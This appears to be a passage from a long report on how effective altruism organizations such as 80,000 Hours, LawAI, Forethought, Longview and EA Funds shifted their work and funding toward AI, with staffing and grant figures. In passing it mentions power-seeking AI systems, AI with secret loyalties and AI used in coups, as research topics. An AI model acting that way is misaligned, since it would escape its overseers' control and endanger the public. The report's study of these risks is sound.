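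Koehler accepted that 80,000 Hours would miss part of its old audience. She hoped to reach others, such as older people who respond to urgency, and expected more impact overall because some careers do much more good than others. Her colleague Chana Messinger called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit", but thought it was worth taking. Bowerman said the purpose of 80,000 Hours was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to recruit people to effective altruism. Nick Laing, a critic who works in global health, replied that it recruited them anyway.

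Noah Birnbaum, an organizer at the University of Chicago, said his student group had been asking everyone who finished its introductory course to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours, but would probably stop because of the change. He and the other organizers had already felt uneasy about presenting the service as neutral between causes when it leaned so heavily towards AI. Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours suggested that student groups offer a choice of several advisers and keep using the career guide.

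Birnbaum's unease is the best argument for the announcement. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought it far better for an organization with strong views to state them than to give "the mere appearance of openness". Jason answered that advisers can hold strong views without steering people by them, as many therapists do. 80,000 Hours had never been that kind of adviser, but he thought it had now moved further from making decisions with its users and closer to recruiting them for the jobs it considered best.

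### Consultation and tone

Laing mainly complained that the announcement barely acknowledged its downsides for people in other fields. Bowerman apologized and said he wished he had done more to limit the hurt. Koehler, who had reviewed the text before publication, wished she had done more to show how carefully staff had weighed the trade-offs.

In *80,000 Hours pivots to AI*, a newcomer to the movement posting as BiologyTranslated argued that 80,000 Hours had made the change without public consultation or warning. BiologyTranslated said that notice would have let groups such as Probably Good, a smaller career adviser, prepare to take over, and given organizers time to replace links in their courses. One commenter questioned whether a few months' warning would have done much beyond softening the shock. Another thought the honest statement was an improvement because the movement's institutions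 had long steered people towards AI. BiologyTranslated moved slightly towards the second view but still wanted large organizations to announce such changes in advance.

Among staff, Messinger came closest to defending the process when she said that 80,000 Hours had been discussing the shift for more than a year. That shows the decision was not hasty, but it makes the lack of notice harder to excuse, since a few months' warning would have done little harm, even to an organization in a hurry.

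### A condition for turning back

80,000 Hours promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, and set a fairly high threshold for changing it. A forum user, untanglerfish, asked for a firmer, public commitment to return to the broader mission if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated test by 2030. Another user asked whether 80,000 Hours would publish its warning signs and how likely it thought the change was to be a mistake. Staff did not answer either user in the thread.

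The website's copy of 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* described AGI by 2030 as plausible until January 2026, when staff changed the wording to "within the next decade". They now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and give neither period a probability above half. 80,000 Hours kept its strategy, which was reasonable because a delay of a few years does little to weaken the case for preparing. But it has not published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell how long a delay would lead it to return to its old mission.

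Some critics thought 80,000 Hours was treating as settled a question that should stay open. One forum writer took the change to mean that the organization considered its analysis of causes finished. Koehler replied that people and organizations trying to do good have always had to choose some intermediate outcome to aim for. Another user suggested that the podcast invite well-informed AGI sceptics, such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, so that its hosts would regularly hear the opposing case. That would have been an easy safeguard against the risk untanglerfish had raised, but nobody replied to this suggestion either.

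### Results

80,000 Hours was already growing before it narrowed its focus. Its figures for 2022 to 2024 are the baseline for judging what came after.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalents) | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 |
| Spending | $6.7 million | $9.1 million | $10.4 million |
| Audience time on the website, podcast and other content (hours) | 446,000 | 531,000 | 579,000 |
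| Applications for advice | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Advice calls | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Headhunting searches | Paused | 98 | 129 |

Advice calls fell in 2024, before the announcement, so the new strategy can't have caused the drop. In the 2025 review, 80,000 Hours said a higher bar for applicants had cut calls by about 20%, but it still expected to hold about 1,400 that year. Four advisers then aimed for roughly 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026, or about 1,200 a year at that pace. The service is therefore somewhat smaller than at its peak in 2023, and much harder to get into than in 2020, when it received 909 applications and held 284 calls.

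By September 2025, people had already spent more than twice as many hours with 80,000 Hours' content as in all of 2024, mainly because of video. The video channel's first long film, about the AI 2027 scenario of rapid progress to superhuman AI, had 5.1 million views by then and more than 10 million by May 2026. The effect of this growth is hard to judge, because people who watch a film may not go on to change jobs. 80,000 Hours itself suspected that the podcast's YouTube viewers might be less engaged than its audience on other platforms.

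Visits to the website fell in 2025, and the newsletter gained subscribers more slowly. In its *Half-year update*, published in March 2026, 80,000 Hours attributed both changes to cuts in marketing. An internal analysis had found that paid advertising did not attract promising users as cheaply as the organization wanted, and 80,000 Hours planned to cut marketing spending from about $3 million a year to $1 million. It is therefore hard to tell from these figures whether the focus on AI put readers off.

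Job placements are closer to what the organization wants to achieve. A survey of 91 employers found about 181 new placements through the job board. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, the board had supplied about a fifth of the top candidates, although it was also sending more weak ones than in 2024. *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (De Santis, August 2026) reported that the headhunters had run 187 searches for 79 organizations in the previous quarter, more searches than in all of 2024. The service had helped place more than 40 people since 2025, and roughly half of the people employers eventually hired for the jobs had never been in its database.

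80,000 Hours reached 50 staff in early 2026. Only 12 worked in career services, which includes advising, headhunting and the job board. Another 11 worked on the podcast and videos, 6 on the website and 15 in operations. Some of the recent growth in staff was unrelated to AI. The operations team had grown partly because 80,000 Hours had to take over its own payroll and accounts when it became legally independent of its parent charity, Effective Ventures, on 1 April 2025. The organization planned to hire many more people in 2026, and Koehler wrote in May that staff now thought growing more slowly in earlier years had probably been a mistake.

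None of these figures shows whether the narrower strategy did more good than the broad one would have. Public interest in AI was rising anyway, and the video program and automated headhunting might have succeeded under the old mission too. 80,000 Hours also warned readers that, for brevity, it had framed its 2025 review more positively than usual. It has since replaced its long reviews with short updates every six months, and as of September 2026 the latest still covered the second half of 2025.

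### Who took up the other causes

The Centre for Effective Altruism was the obvious candidate to take over career advice across all causes, because it had committed to promoting the movement's principles without favouring any one cause. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, wanted a cause-neutral job board and advice service to exist but thought his organization shouldn't run them, since it had no significant staff or systems for career advice. He pointed to Probably Good instead. Conor Barnes, who ran the 80,000 Hours job board, described a rough division of labour in which 80,000 Hours would cover existential risk, Probably Good would lean towards global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers would serve people who wanted to help animals.

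Probably Good was already rebuilding. It had stopped offering one-to-one advice, but *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service* announced its return in 2025 for people at any career stage and across a range of causes. By November it had roughly doubled its capacity, according to *Scaling our one-on-one career advising*. It launched a much improved job board in April 2026, and around that time published a post titled *We grew ~10x last year*. In the comments, Probably Good said it differed from other advisers mainly in the breadth of causes it covers and people it can help.

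Growth rates alone do not show how much of the gap Probably Good has filled. Doubling a small advising team might add a few hundred calls a year or far fewer, while 80,000 Hours held more than 1,300 in 2024. In March 2025, Laing called the alternatives "minnows" by comparison. Probably Good has grown since then, but the current sizes of its advising service and Animal Advocacy Careers' are uncertain.

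Funding for careers outside AI was also growing. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy described grants for career programs aimed at doctors, mid-career professionals and students, though it considered the work to be at an early stage. Career advice may be scarcest in biosecurity and nuclear security. 80,000 Hours had invited someone to start a career service for the parts of those fields unrelated to AI, and neither of the two smaller advisers specializes in them.

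### The strategy in 2026

80,000 Hours restated its strategy in May 2026 and changed little of substance. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes its focus as "existential-scale issues" arising from advanced AI, such as AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological threats that AI makes worse. It now says that AI able to do most economically valuable cognitive work will probably exist by 2040 and could come much sooner. Staff chose that cautious date so the document wouldn't become outdated, and it is not their actual forecast.

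The formal mission of 80,000 Hours is to provide free research, information and support to help people find high-impact careers, and it has never mentioned AI. The organization also still calls itself cause-neutral, meaning it would change its work if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem. But its plans for new articles and podcast episodes make the pivot to AI obvious.

80,000 Hours began by advising individuals on their careers, but it has recently also tried to change what the public demands of governments. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, from November 2026, the podcast host Wiblin (2026) offered seven projects for people who can't work on AI full time. He argued that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already want AI developed more carefully, and that politicians would act if voters cared enough about it.

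## The Legal Priorities Project and Forethought: research institutes with new names and agendas

Two research institutes changed both their work and their names, while 80,000 Hours changed only its work. The Legal Priorities Project became the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) around the start of 2024. The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research closed in 2024, and a new group called Forethought took over its legal and administrative base. Both institutes had started from the academic question of which problems most deserve attention, though their longtermist outlook made them narrower than Rethink Priorities or the old 80,000 Hours.

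### Law for the long-term future

Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched the Legal Priorities Project at Harvard Law School in 2019, with help from two colleagues. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, they wanted to find where legal research could have the most impact. When the project introduced itself to the effective altruism movement in August 2020, it called its field a subset of global priorities research, which uses mainly philosophy and economics to study how to improve the world as much as possible. The four causes it listed were governing advanced AI, reducing risks from synthetic biology, reducing extreme risks from climate change, and improving how institutions are designed and make decisions.

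A full agenda, *Legal Priorities Research* by Winter, Schuett and colleagues, followed in January 2021. It argued that choosing between causes was important and neglected in legal scholarship. Its main subjects were AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and research on legal research itself, with space governance and animal law left for later. Climate change was no longer a main subject, although a chapter on it was in preparation by 2022. Neither the launch list nor the agenda included global health or poverty.

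By 2022 much of the project's research concerned the legal protection of future generations against threats of any kind. Martínez and Winter surveyed legal academics around the world and studied whether people in different cultures think the law should protect those not yet born. Staff did research for a proposed British law on future generations, a United Nations declaration, and the Maastricht Principles, which consolidate states' existing duties to future generations. A writing competition offered prizes of up to $30,000 for papers on how governments should count catastrophes in cost-benefit analysis. The project did this work with the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff and about $1.1 million a year.

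Some of the project's methods might have helped compare different risks. In one set of planned experiments, real judges would decide the same cases under different laws, in scenarios that included pandemics, AI and climate change. Staff also proposed a "Most Important Case Hypothesis", which held that a law's overall effect depends less on how it works on average than on how it handles a few extreme situations. If that is right, researchers can judge a law by asking forecasters how much it changes the probability of a particular catastrophe. They could then rank a rule for AI developers against one for virology laboratories, which is close to cross-cause prioritization. LawAI's *Research* lists neither method among its workstreams.

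### Five reasons for the change

In its 2022 annual report, published in May 2023, the Legal Priorities Project gave several reasons for its new direction, three of them about AI. Staff expected transformative AI much sooner than they had when they wrote the agenda. ChatGPT and its successors had made lawyers and officials take the subject seriously. Researchers also increasingly agreed on some useful measures, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power, to which lawyers could make specific contributions.

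The other two reasons concerned the old agenda. Legal academics and policymakers had become less receptive to openly longtermist work after FTX collapsed. The project also believed it had already had notable success in arguing that future generations deserve legal protection, so it expected further research to bring smaller gains in insight and reputation.

That last argument is the weakest of the five. Persuading people that the law should protect future generations doesn't settle what the law should say or whether courts would enforce it, and those seem like the harder questions. The British bill and the UN declaration suggest that opportunities for this work remained. Wariness after FTX made the work harder to promote, but no less valuable. Still, a team of fewer than seven people could not pursue every opportunity, and if its AI timelines were right, the first three reasons could have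 justified the change on their own.

Money may also have influenced the project's turn to AI. By July 2022 it had received nearly $1.2 million from the FTX Future Fund, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Institute for Law and AI*. That was about three times the total the page listed from two other funders. So the project was rewriting its strategy just after it lost a major backer. It said that some large effective altruist grantmakers had scaled back and that it wanted to rely on more donors, but it did not give the loss as a reason for choosing AI.

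### From more AI to only AI

In May 2023 the Legal Priorities Project said it would put AI ahead of other existential risks, though it still had work on biological risk under way. It said it would start no major new projects on general legal protection for future generations, apart from occasional exceptions. Its *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts*, dated 28 November 2023, introduced 283 pages of literature reviews, all on AI governance. On 7 February 2024 the organization advertised a summer fellowship as LawAI, "formerly the Legal Priorities Project", and asked for research topics that would reduce risks from transformative AI.

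The new name therefore dates from the ten weeks between those two posts, after most of the change in the research. LawAI says that its leaders looked at problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time, and saw a gap in rigorous research on it. The name probably helped as well, since a legislator can tell at once what an institute for law and AI does, while "legal priorities" needs an explanation that leads to longtermism, which the project had just found harder to win support for.

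The organization's events also narrowed to AI. The Legal Priorities Project's *Highlights from LPP's field-building efforts* describes a 2022 summer institute with sessions on AI governance, catastrophic climate change and lawsuits to limit biological risk. At its 2025 successor, the Summer Institute on Law and AI, participants discussed liability, insurance and export controls for AI.

### What LawAI does now

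LawAI grew from 20 to 28 staff during 2025 and spent $5.1 million, more than four times the project's spending in 2022. Its *Annual Report 2025*, published in 2026, describes three research teams.

The US team studies what powers regulators already have, how they could regulate AI through the computing power it needs, and how liability and insurance will work when AI causes harm. In 2025 it briefed congressional staff on a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. It concluded that the proposal raised serious problems under the Byrd Rule, which limits what the Senate can put in a budget bill.

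The EU team works on the parts of the European Union's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter of its code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The team is also writing a detailed legal commentary on these rules with the University of Cambridge.

The third team, Legal Frontiers, develops ideas for problems that more capable AI may cause later. Its main idea is law-following AI. When an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks the law, the usual legal question is which human should pay. LawAI proposes also requiring developers to build agents that refuse illegal actions, even when a user orders them. Winter argued to a European Parliament committee in July 2025 that laws have democratic legitimacy that a company's chosen values lack, that voters can change them, and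 that an agent that obeys every order is dangerous in the wrong hands. Hard questions remain, such as which laws an agent should follow and how it should act when lawyers disagree about what a law means. LawAI started an annual workshop in 2025 to work on them.

A follow-up paper by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi applies the idea to treaties. If a state's AI agents follow a treaty, other states have more reason to trust that state's promises. Alan Rozenshtein, a visiting fellow, examined the related danger that a US president could use AI to replace many of the people who now limit presidential power.

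LawAI has broadened its work again, but only within AI. In 2023 it planned to focus on US law and quick reports because it thought powerful AI might arrive soon. By 2025 it had a European team, a scholarly commentary whose full benefits will take years to appear, and a book with Oxford University Press. Its theme for 2026, "radical optionality", means designing policies that keep governments able to respond in different ways, since nobody knows how AI will develop. That is a sensible response to uncertainty about AI, though an organization that applied the same approach to choosing causes might have kept some of its other programs.

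Training has grown fastest at LawAI, which received 6,089 applications for its seasonal research fellowships in 2025, up from 638 the year before. The increase is better evidence of interest in working on AI law than of the program's quality. Hiring is a clearer sign of results. Two former LawAI research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and three more people from its programs were due to follow in 2026.

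### Which subjects survived

| Subject before 2023 | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI governance | The whole agenda, divided among three teams |
| Institutional design | Continued as research on AI regulators and their powers |
| International law on existential risk | Continued in part, as research on AI treaties and institutions |
| Legal protection of future generations | No longer a research program |
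| Synthetic biology and climate change | No longer research programs |
| Space governance and animal law | Not among current workstreams |
| Ranking causes for legal research | No longer a research program |

The researchers' skills transferred to AI more easily than their earlier subjects did. Someone who knows how to design a regulator for uncertain risks can apply that knowledge to AI. Several of the project's leading people stayed on, including Winter, Maas and Mackenzie Arnold, who now directs US policy. Cullen O'Keefe, who helped start the project and sat on its board while at OpenAI, became research director.

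No other organization seems to have taken over the work on future generations. Former participants started training programs in Kenya, Peru and Mexico, but these did not replace a legal research team. Two academics from the earlier period remain research affiliates of LawAI: John Bliss, who was writing a book about advocates working on existential risk, and Jeff Sebo, who had written on longtermism and animal law. They can pursue those subjects at their universities, but that is a much smaller commitment than an institute with its own budget.

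### The first Forethought

William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, and Laura Pomarius announced the earlier Forethought Foundation in December 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism incubated it. The foundation planned to complement the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which has since closed, by supporting scholars elsewhere (Forethought Foundation, 2018). It offered graduate students in philosophy and economics £5,000 a year and the chance to apply for full funding for their degrees. It also planned larger research grants.

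The foundation favoured a focus on the long-term future, but it wanted to fund critics of that view as well as defenders. Its team of four, with MacAskill as director, hoped to raise £1.5 million for the first two years. Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research* lists a grant of £278,488 for this academic work.

The Forethought Foundation's research was not especially about AI. In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez, later a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, published a long study of whether the collapse of civilization would lead directly to human extinction. She also gave a talk that year on how to do empirical research on cause prioritization. The economist Philip Trammell, one of the original four, was still recruiting for a summer course on economic theory and global prioritization in January 2023. The foundation shut down in 2024, according to the EA Forum's *Forethought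 Foundation*.

### A new group with the old name

The present Forethought started in mid-2024 and introduced itself publicly in March 2025. The foundation's fellowships had ended, and Forethought considers itself a new project with a new team. It kept the foundation's legal and administrative base so it could start quickly, and kept part of the name because the founders had considered about 500 others and liked none better.

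MacAskill was the main link between the foundation and Forethought. Of his three co-founders, Max Dalton, the director, had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, Amrit Sidhu-Brar had been director of operations at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Tom Davidson had written reports on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy. Forethought's *About us* page lists 14 staff, including nine researchers. MacAskill is the only one of them who was on the foundation's original team.

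Forethought's change was closer to one organization closing and another opening than to the gradual change at LawAI. The charity's agenda and mission plainly shifted to AI, but few staff moved from the old team to the new one, which weakens the case for calling it a pivot. Either way, the program that funded academics ended, and Forethought does not seem to have handed it to anyone else.

### The papers of 2025

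Moorhouse and MacAskill set out the agenda in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in March 2025. An intelligence explosion usually means a period in which AI systems improve AI, the better systems improve it further, and progress accelerates. Even if this feedback loop never happens, the computing power behind AI stops growing, and algorithms improve more slowly, Moorhouse and MacAskill still expect very rapid technological progress once AI can do the work of human researchers, possibly a century's worth in a decade.

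Governments would then face in a few years problems that might otherwise have arrived over generations. One is AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Others include new weapons of mass destruction, automated armies, dictatorship, and the question of what rights digital minds should have. In *Donate*, Forethought argues that these other problems are particularly neglected because most earlier work went to controlling the goals of AI systems. Forethought now compares problems within AI using the neglectedness test that the movement once used to compare whole causes.

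Davidson's April 2025 work on AI-enabled coups addresses one of these problems. Anyone who seizes a country normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI can replace them, a small group could take power without their cooperation. LawAI's law-following agents are one possible defence, and Forethought is developing another, ways to check AI systems for secret loyalties.

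Forethought's *Better Futures* series asks whether longtermists have concentrated too much on survival. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving humanity's future would be only 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is then 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16%. The argument's weakness is that it depends on someone being able to predictably improve the quality of the distant future, which is much harder to test than whether a safety measure reduces a near-term danger. The series continues the foundation's old questions about value and long-term impact, which AI has made urgent.

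Staff do not all agree on which AI problems matter most. In 2025, for example, some of the team were quite worried about gradual disempowerment, while another member thought people would probably see the bad outcomes coming and act. A critic replied that foresight doesn't help much when competition pushes every company and country the same way.

### Influence and money

Forethought, a small research group, says that 80,000 Hours, a much larger career adviser, named Forethought's work as one of the main influences on its new ranking of the problems it recommends working on, which put extreme concentration of power second. The claim appears in an appeal for donations, but it fits the new articles 80,000 Hours published after its own change of strategy.

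Two wealthy donors, whom Forethought did not name, funded its launch. A reader objected that a group working on AI should name its donors, since conflicts of interest are common in the field. By November 2025, Forethought reported that Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving had evaluated and endorsed it and were recommending it to their donors. It had enough money to operate at its existing size until mid-December 2026.

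Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million to continue the work on coups, attract more researchers to the field, and begin studying digital rights and space governance. In 2021, the Legal Priorities Project had listed space governance as a topic to take up later. Forethought came to the subject through AI, because very rapid technological progress could make resources in space usable much sooner, which would require decisions about who gets them.

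## Donor advisers and pooled funds: Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and EA Funds

Donor advisers and pooled funds employ few people but direct far more money than they spend on themselves. Longview Philanthropy, which recommends Forethought to its clients, had ten grantmakers in November 2025 and had directed over $50 million that year. If an organization like this hires people who know AI and nobody who knows pandemics, its donors' money will probably shift toward AI, even if the donors haven't changed their minds.

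Longview has put most of its new grantmaking staff into AI but kept a smaller nuclear program. EA Funds closed its fund for the long-term future in August 2026 and opened one for AI. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs, still moves most of its money to global health and climate.

### How research becomes a grant

Longview's fullest service is for people who give more than $1 million a year. Longview said in early 2025 that its staff brief these donors on AI, biosecurity or nuclear weapons and introduce them to experts. The staff then recommend grants, check the recipients and later assess the results. The service is free because other donors pay Longview's running costs. Clients can turn down any recommendation, but they mostly see projects that Longview's staff had the time and knowledge to investigate.

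Donors to a pooled fund let its managers choose the grants. The Animal Welfare Fund's *July to December 2025* (2026) shows how this works at one of the four funds run by EA Funds. Managers rejected 97 of 134 applications at a first look, evaluated the other 37 and approved 21, worth about $2.5 million. The fund itself paid out only $944,000 in that period. Some of the remaining grants were awaiting payment, and partner funders paid for others on the managers' advice.

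EA Funds argues for donating through a fund because managers who read thousands of applications hear about small projects that most individual donors would miss, and can spread the cost of legal and financial checks over many grants. It accepts that some well-connected donors can find better opportunities themselves.

Other grants start with a researcher's own idea. Christian Ruhl, who co-led the catastrophic-risk fund at Founders Pledge, had studied ways to limit the damage after nuclear weapons have been used. According to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report*, staff drew on this research to develop a proposal with Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The resulting $400,000 grant was the fund's largest of 2025. The fund would probably have spent the money on something else if a different researcher had held Ruhl's job.

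Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge at least 10% of their income to charity, warned that major funders often responded to grants from Longview's public fund by giving the same recipients less. Those funders then had more to spend on other longtermist projects, so someone who gave to the fund out of concern about pandemics could end up paying partly for AI work.

### Longview's growing AI program

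Longview, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, concentrated on threats to humanity's long-term future. At the end of 2024 its three main areas were AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, but it had also made substantial grants in global health and animal welfare.

Longview then quickly expanded its AI staff, from two AI grantmakers in early 2025 to six by the end of the year. In November 2026, it listed ten people in its AI program, including a chief of staff, and four in its nuclear program, the same number as a year earlier. It had no separate biosecurity program. Longview still counts biological threats among the risks it wants to reduce, and one member of its advisory team covers biosecurity in research and communications for donors.

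Grants from Longview's public fund also shifted toward AI. Longview and Giving What We Can launched the Longtermism Fund in August 2022 and later renamed it the Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview reported eight grants totaling $732,000 for 2023. Judging by the projects' descriptions, about 59% of that was for AI, 31% for biosecurity and 10% for nuclear risk. In 2024 the fund gave out about $1.3 million, of which 57% went to six European civil society organizations helping to draft the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. No grant that year was for biosecurity alone, although the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises on both biosecurity and AI, received $150,000. All the work Longview described for its six 2025 grants concerned AI, including AI's potential to help people misuse biology.

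These sums are small enough that one urgent opportunity can change the percentages. The European grants were one such opportunity, because the organizations needed money quickly and from a variety of sources to remain credibly independent. Longview was also more selective with this fund than with its other grantmaking, looking for projects that would benefit from having many supporters and whose case a wide range of donors could understand.

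Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, which supports only AI work, raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid $11.1 million to 18 organizations, about three times what the Emerging Challenges Fund granted in four years. Longview offers the fund to people giving more than $100,000 and sends them its reports privately. This lets it support confidential or riskier projects, but it also means that outsiders can no longer see much of what Longview supports.

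Longview has a fund for digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally. When Longview promoted its funds in November 2025, one commenter endorsed its Frontier AI Fund but not the digital sentience fund, fearing that it would recruit people to study whether today's AIs are conscious and would neglect the far future. The digital sentience fund's manager replied that the long-term future was his main goal too, and that broad research and recruitment were among the best ways to influence it. Donors who have decided to fund AI work still rely on a fund manager's judgment about which AI questions matter.

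Longview Philanthropy announced in 2026 that it was closing the Emerging Challenges Fund, which had raised money from more than 2,000 donors and granted over $3.5 million. Longview explained in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that a public "cross-cause" fund takes sustained attention and that Longview's strength is advising major donors. Here "cross-cause" means only that the fund covered several catastrophic risks. The explanation is plausible because the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $700 each, and a single Longview client could give more than that total.

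Longview's work on nuclear weapons is the main reason not to call it an AI organization. Philanthropic funding for nuclear policy had halved to under $40 million a year, so even a small team could have considerable influence. In 2025 Longview, Founders Pledge and two other funders started the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. The consortium received nearly 500 applications to its first open call and awarded a total of $5.44 million to 12 projects. Longview has greatly increased its focus on AI, mostly by adding AI staff and funds, and biosecurity has lost the most prominence in its work.

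### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds had run the Long-Term Future Fund since 2017. The fund made more than 820 grants averaging a little over $40,000, for a total of just under $35 million, and gave many organizations and researchers their first funding. It could fund anything that might improve the long-term future, but in its last few years it mostly funded work on AI risk.

On 11 August 2026, EA Funds announced that it was closing this fund and launching the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund mainly supports technical AI safety and AI governance, along with related work such as forecasting and training. A small minority of grants may go to other questions that AI raises, including digital sentience. For now, the fund will support biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they overlap with AI, because its staff see fewer opportunities in those fields and have little expertise in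 them.

The fund started with about $1 million and no published fundraising target. EA Funds says only that the field could use several times that amount. Most grants will be under $150,000, grants above $300,000 will be rare, and the fund does not expect to make any above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. At an average of $100,000 each, the starting money would pay for about ten grants.

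EA Funds expects people who have become rich from AI to give much more in the coming years, and it thinks the field has too few organizations ready to use the money. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether someone tries an idea or stays in a safe job, and many large funders don't make grants that small. EA Funds therefore takes applications at any time and accepts that most projects will achieve little. The plan's weak point is the supply of good founders. EA Funds admits it can't create them, but it hopes that quick, reliable funding will persuade more people to try.

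Most of the "new full-time team" that EA Funds promised was not yet in place at launch. Lowe Lundin, who had run an AI grantmaking program at the Astralis Foundation, headed the fund, and EA Funds was still recruiting a full-time program officer to work with him. Loïc Watine, who came from the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action, has been director of EA Funds since January 2026 and oversees all four funds.

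### Why the old fund closed

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives Caleb Parikh's reasons for closing the Long-Term Future Fund, which he led. Few others had funded AI safety in 2017, but many now did, and he and the other managers had found uses for their time that seemed more valuable. Some of the grants he most wanted to make, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, also created legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds, so he had begun to limit what he would consider. Parikh says such grants remain within the new fund's scope and that, as he understands it, EA Funds and the Centre are working to make them easier to process.

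Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmaking is the best way to develop good judgement about AI. His fund had relied on people who spent most of their time running organizations or doing research and made grants on the side. He thought this kept them in touch with the work and made them quicker to notice overlooked ideas. Lundin's fund is using full-time staff instead. But Parikh accepts that dedicated staff are better at handling large numbers of small grants, as the new fund plans to do, and he has agreed to advise it.

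EA Funds dropped the old name because Parikh thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. A new team using the same name would have started with a reputation it hadn't earned. On this view, donors to a pooled fund are relying mainly on the judgement of the people who run it.

The outgoing managers gave about $0.9 million of their remaining money to the new fund and kept about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects. They planned to distribute most of what they kept through Lightcone Commons, a platform started by one of them, Oliver Habryka. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away.

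Lightcone waived its fees on this money to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest. A reader pointed out a bigger problem than the fees, which was that evaluators in such a small field would often be judging friends and former colleagues. Moving the money to another platform doesn't solve this, and a new team at EA Funds will face it too.

### The Animal Welfare Fund as a model

EA Funds wants the AI fund to grow as its Animal Welfare Fund has. It credits that fund's success mainly to Karolina Sarek, who took a full-time role there and hired a strong team. Two full-time fund managers joined in May 2025.

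By November 2025 the Animal Welfare Fund (2025) had recommended 45 grants worth $4.2 million that year. It expected to pass $6 million by the end of December, well above its total for 2024, despite pausing grantmaking for two months over the summer. It wanted to distribute at least $20 million in 2026 and already had commitments of about $8.4 million.

The fund's best examples show that small grants can achieve a lot when few others fund the work. It gave $28,500 to a group campaigning in Slovenia, where a ban on cages affecting 270,000 hens became law in August 2025. Another $290,000 helped start campaigns that won shrimp welfare commitments from six European retailers within ten months. The fund chose these examples itself, and the Slovenian ban might have passed without its help, but the grants were small for changes of that size.

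AI safety is a more crowded field for a new fund than animal welfare. The Animal Welfare Fund can look for countries and species that other donors ignore, while the AI fund has to find projects that many other AI grantmakers have missed. A full-time team may make the AI fund faster and more reliable without making neglected projects as easy to find.

EA Funds as a whole has not pivoted to AI. Its Animal Welfare Fund was larger and growing quickly when the AI fund opened, and EA Funds still had separate funds for global health and effective altruism infrastructure. It has narrowed its work on catastrophic risk, where the old fund had already drifted towards AI.

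### Donations caught between two closures

Giving What We Can runs a Risks and Resilience Fund for people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks without choosing projects themselves. Its researchers assess other grantmakers and pass the money to those they trust. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) recommended Longview's fund, and Giving What We Can then planned to send it half of the Risks and Resilience Fund's money. Giving What We Can relied on only one other grantmaker, the Long-Term Future Fund, and lost both in 2026.

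Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) describes how its researchers approached eight grantmakers in search of replacements. Only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for an evaluation in 2026. The researchers would not simply transfer their trust to the Transformative AI Fund, because it had a new team and a different scope. They plan to evaluate it in 2027, once it has made some grants.

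Donations that arrived before October 2026 will still go to the final rounds of the two closing funds. Some or all of the money given since then will wait until Giving What We Can finishes its 2027 evaluations. Giving What We Can may send part of that money to nuclear work sooner, but probably not all, because its donors disagree about which risks matter. Longview has been directing its own former small donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, which Longview says it has not evaluated in depth.

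### Founders Pledge as a contrast

Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to commit to giving charity part of what they earn from selling their companies, then helps them decide where to give it. Its *Impact Summary* (2026) reports that in 2025 the organization directed $196 million to charities and funds its researchers recommend. Most of that money went to work unrelated to AI.

| Program | Contributions in 2025 |
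|---|---|
| Global health and development | $124.9 million |
| Climate Fund | $55 million |
| Global catastrophic risks | $10.8 million |

The climate figure depends heavily on one anonymous donor's $50 million gift to the Climate Fund, the largest single gift in Founders Pledge's history, according to its *5 Moments of Progress We’re Proud Of*. Without it, the Climate Fund would have received less than the catastrophic-risk program. Contributions to reduce catastrophic risks grew by 277%, but from only about $3 million.

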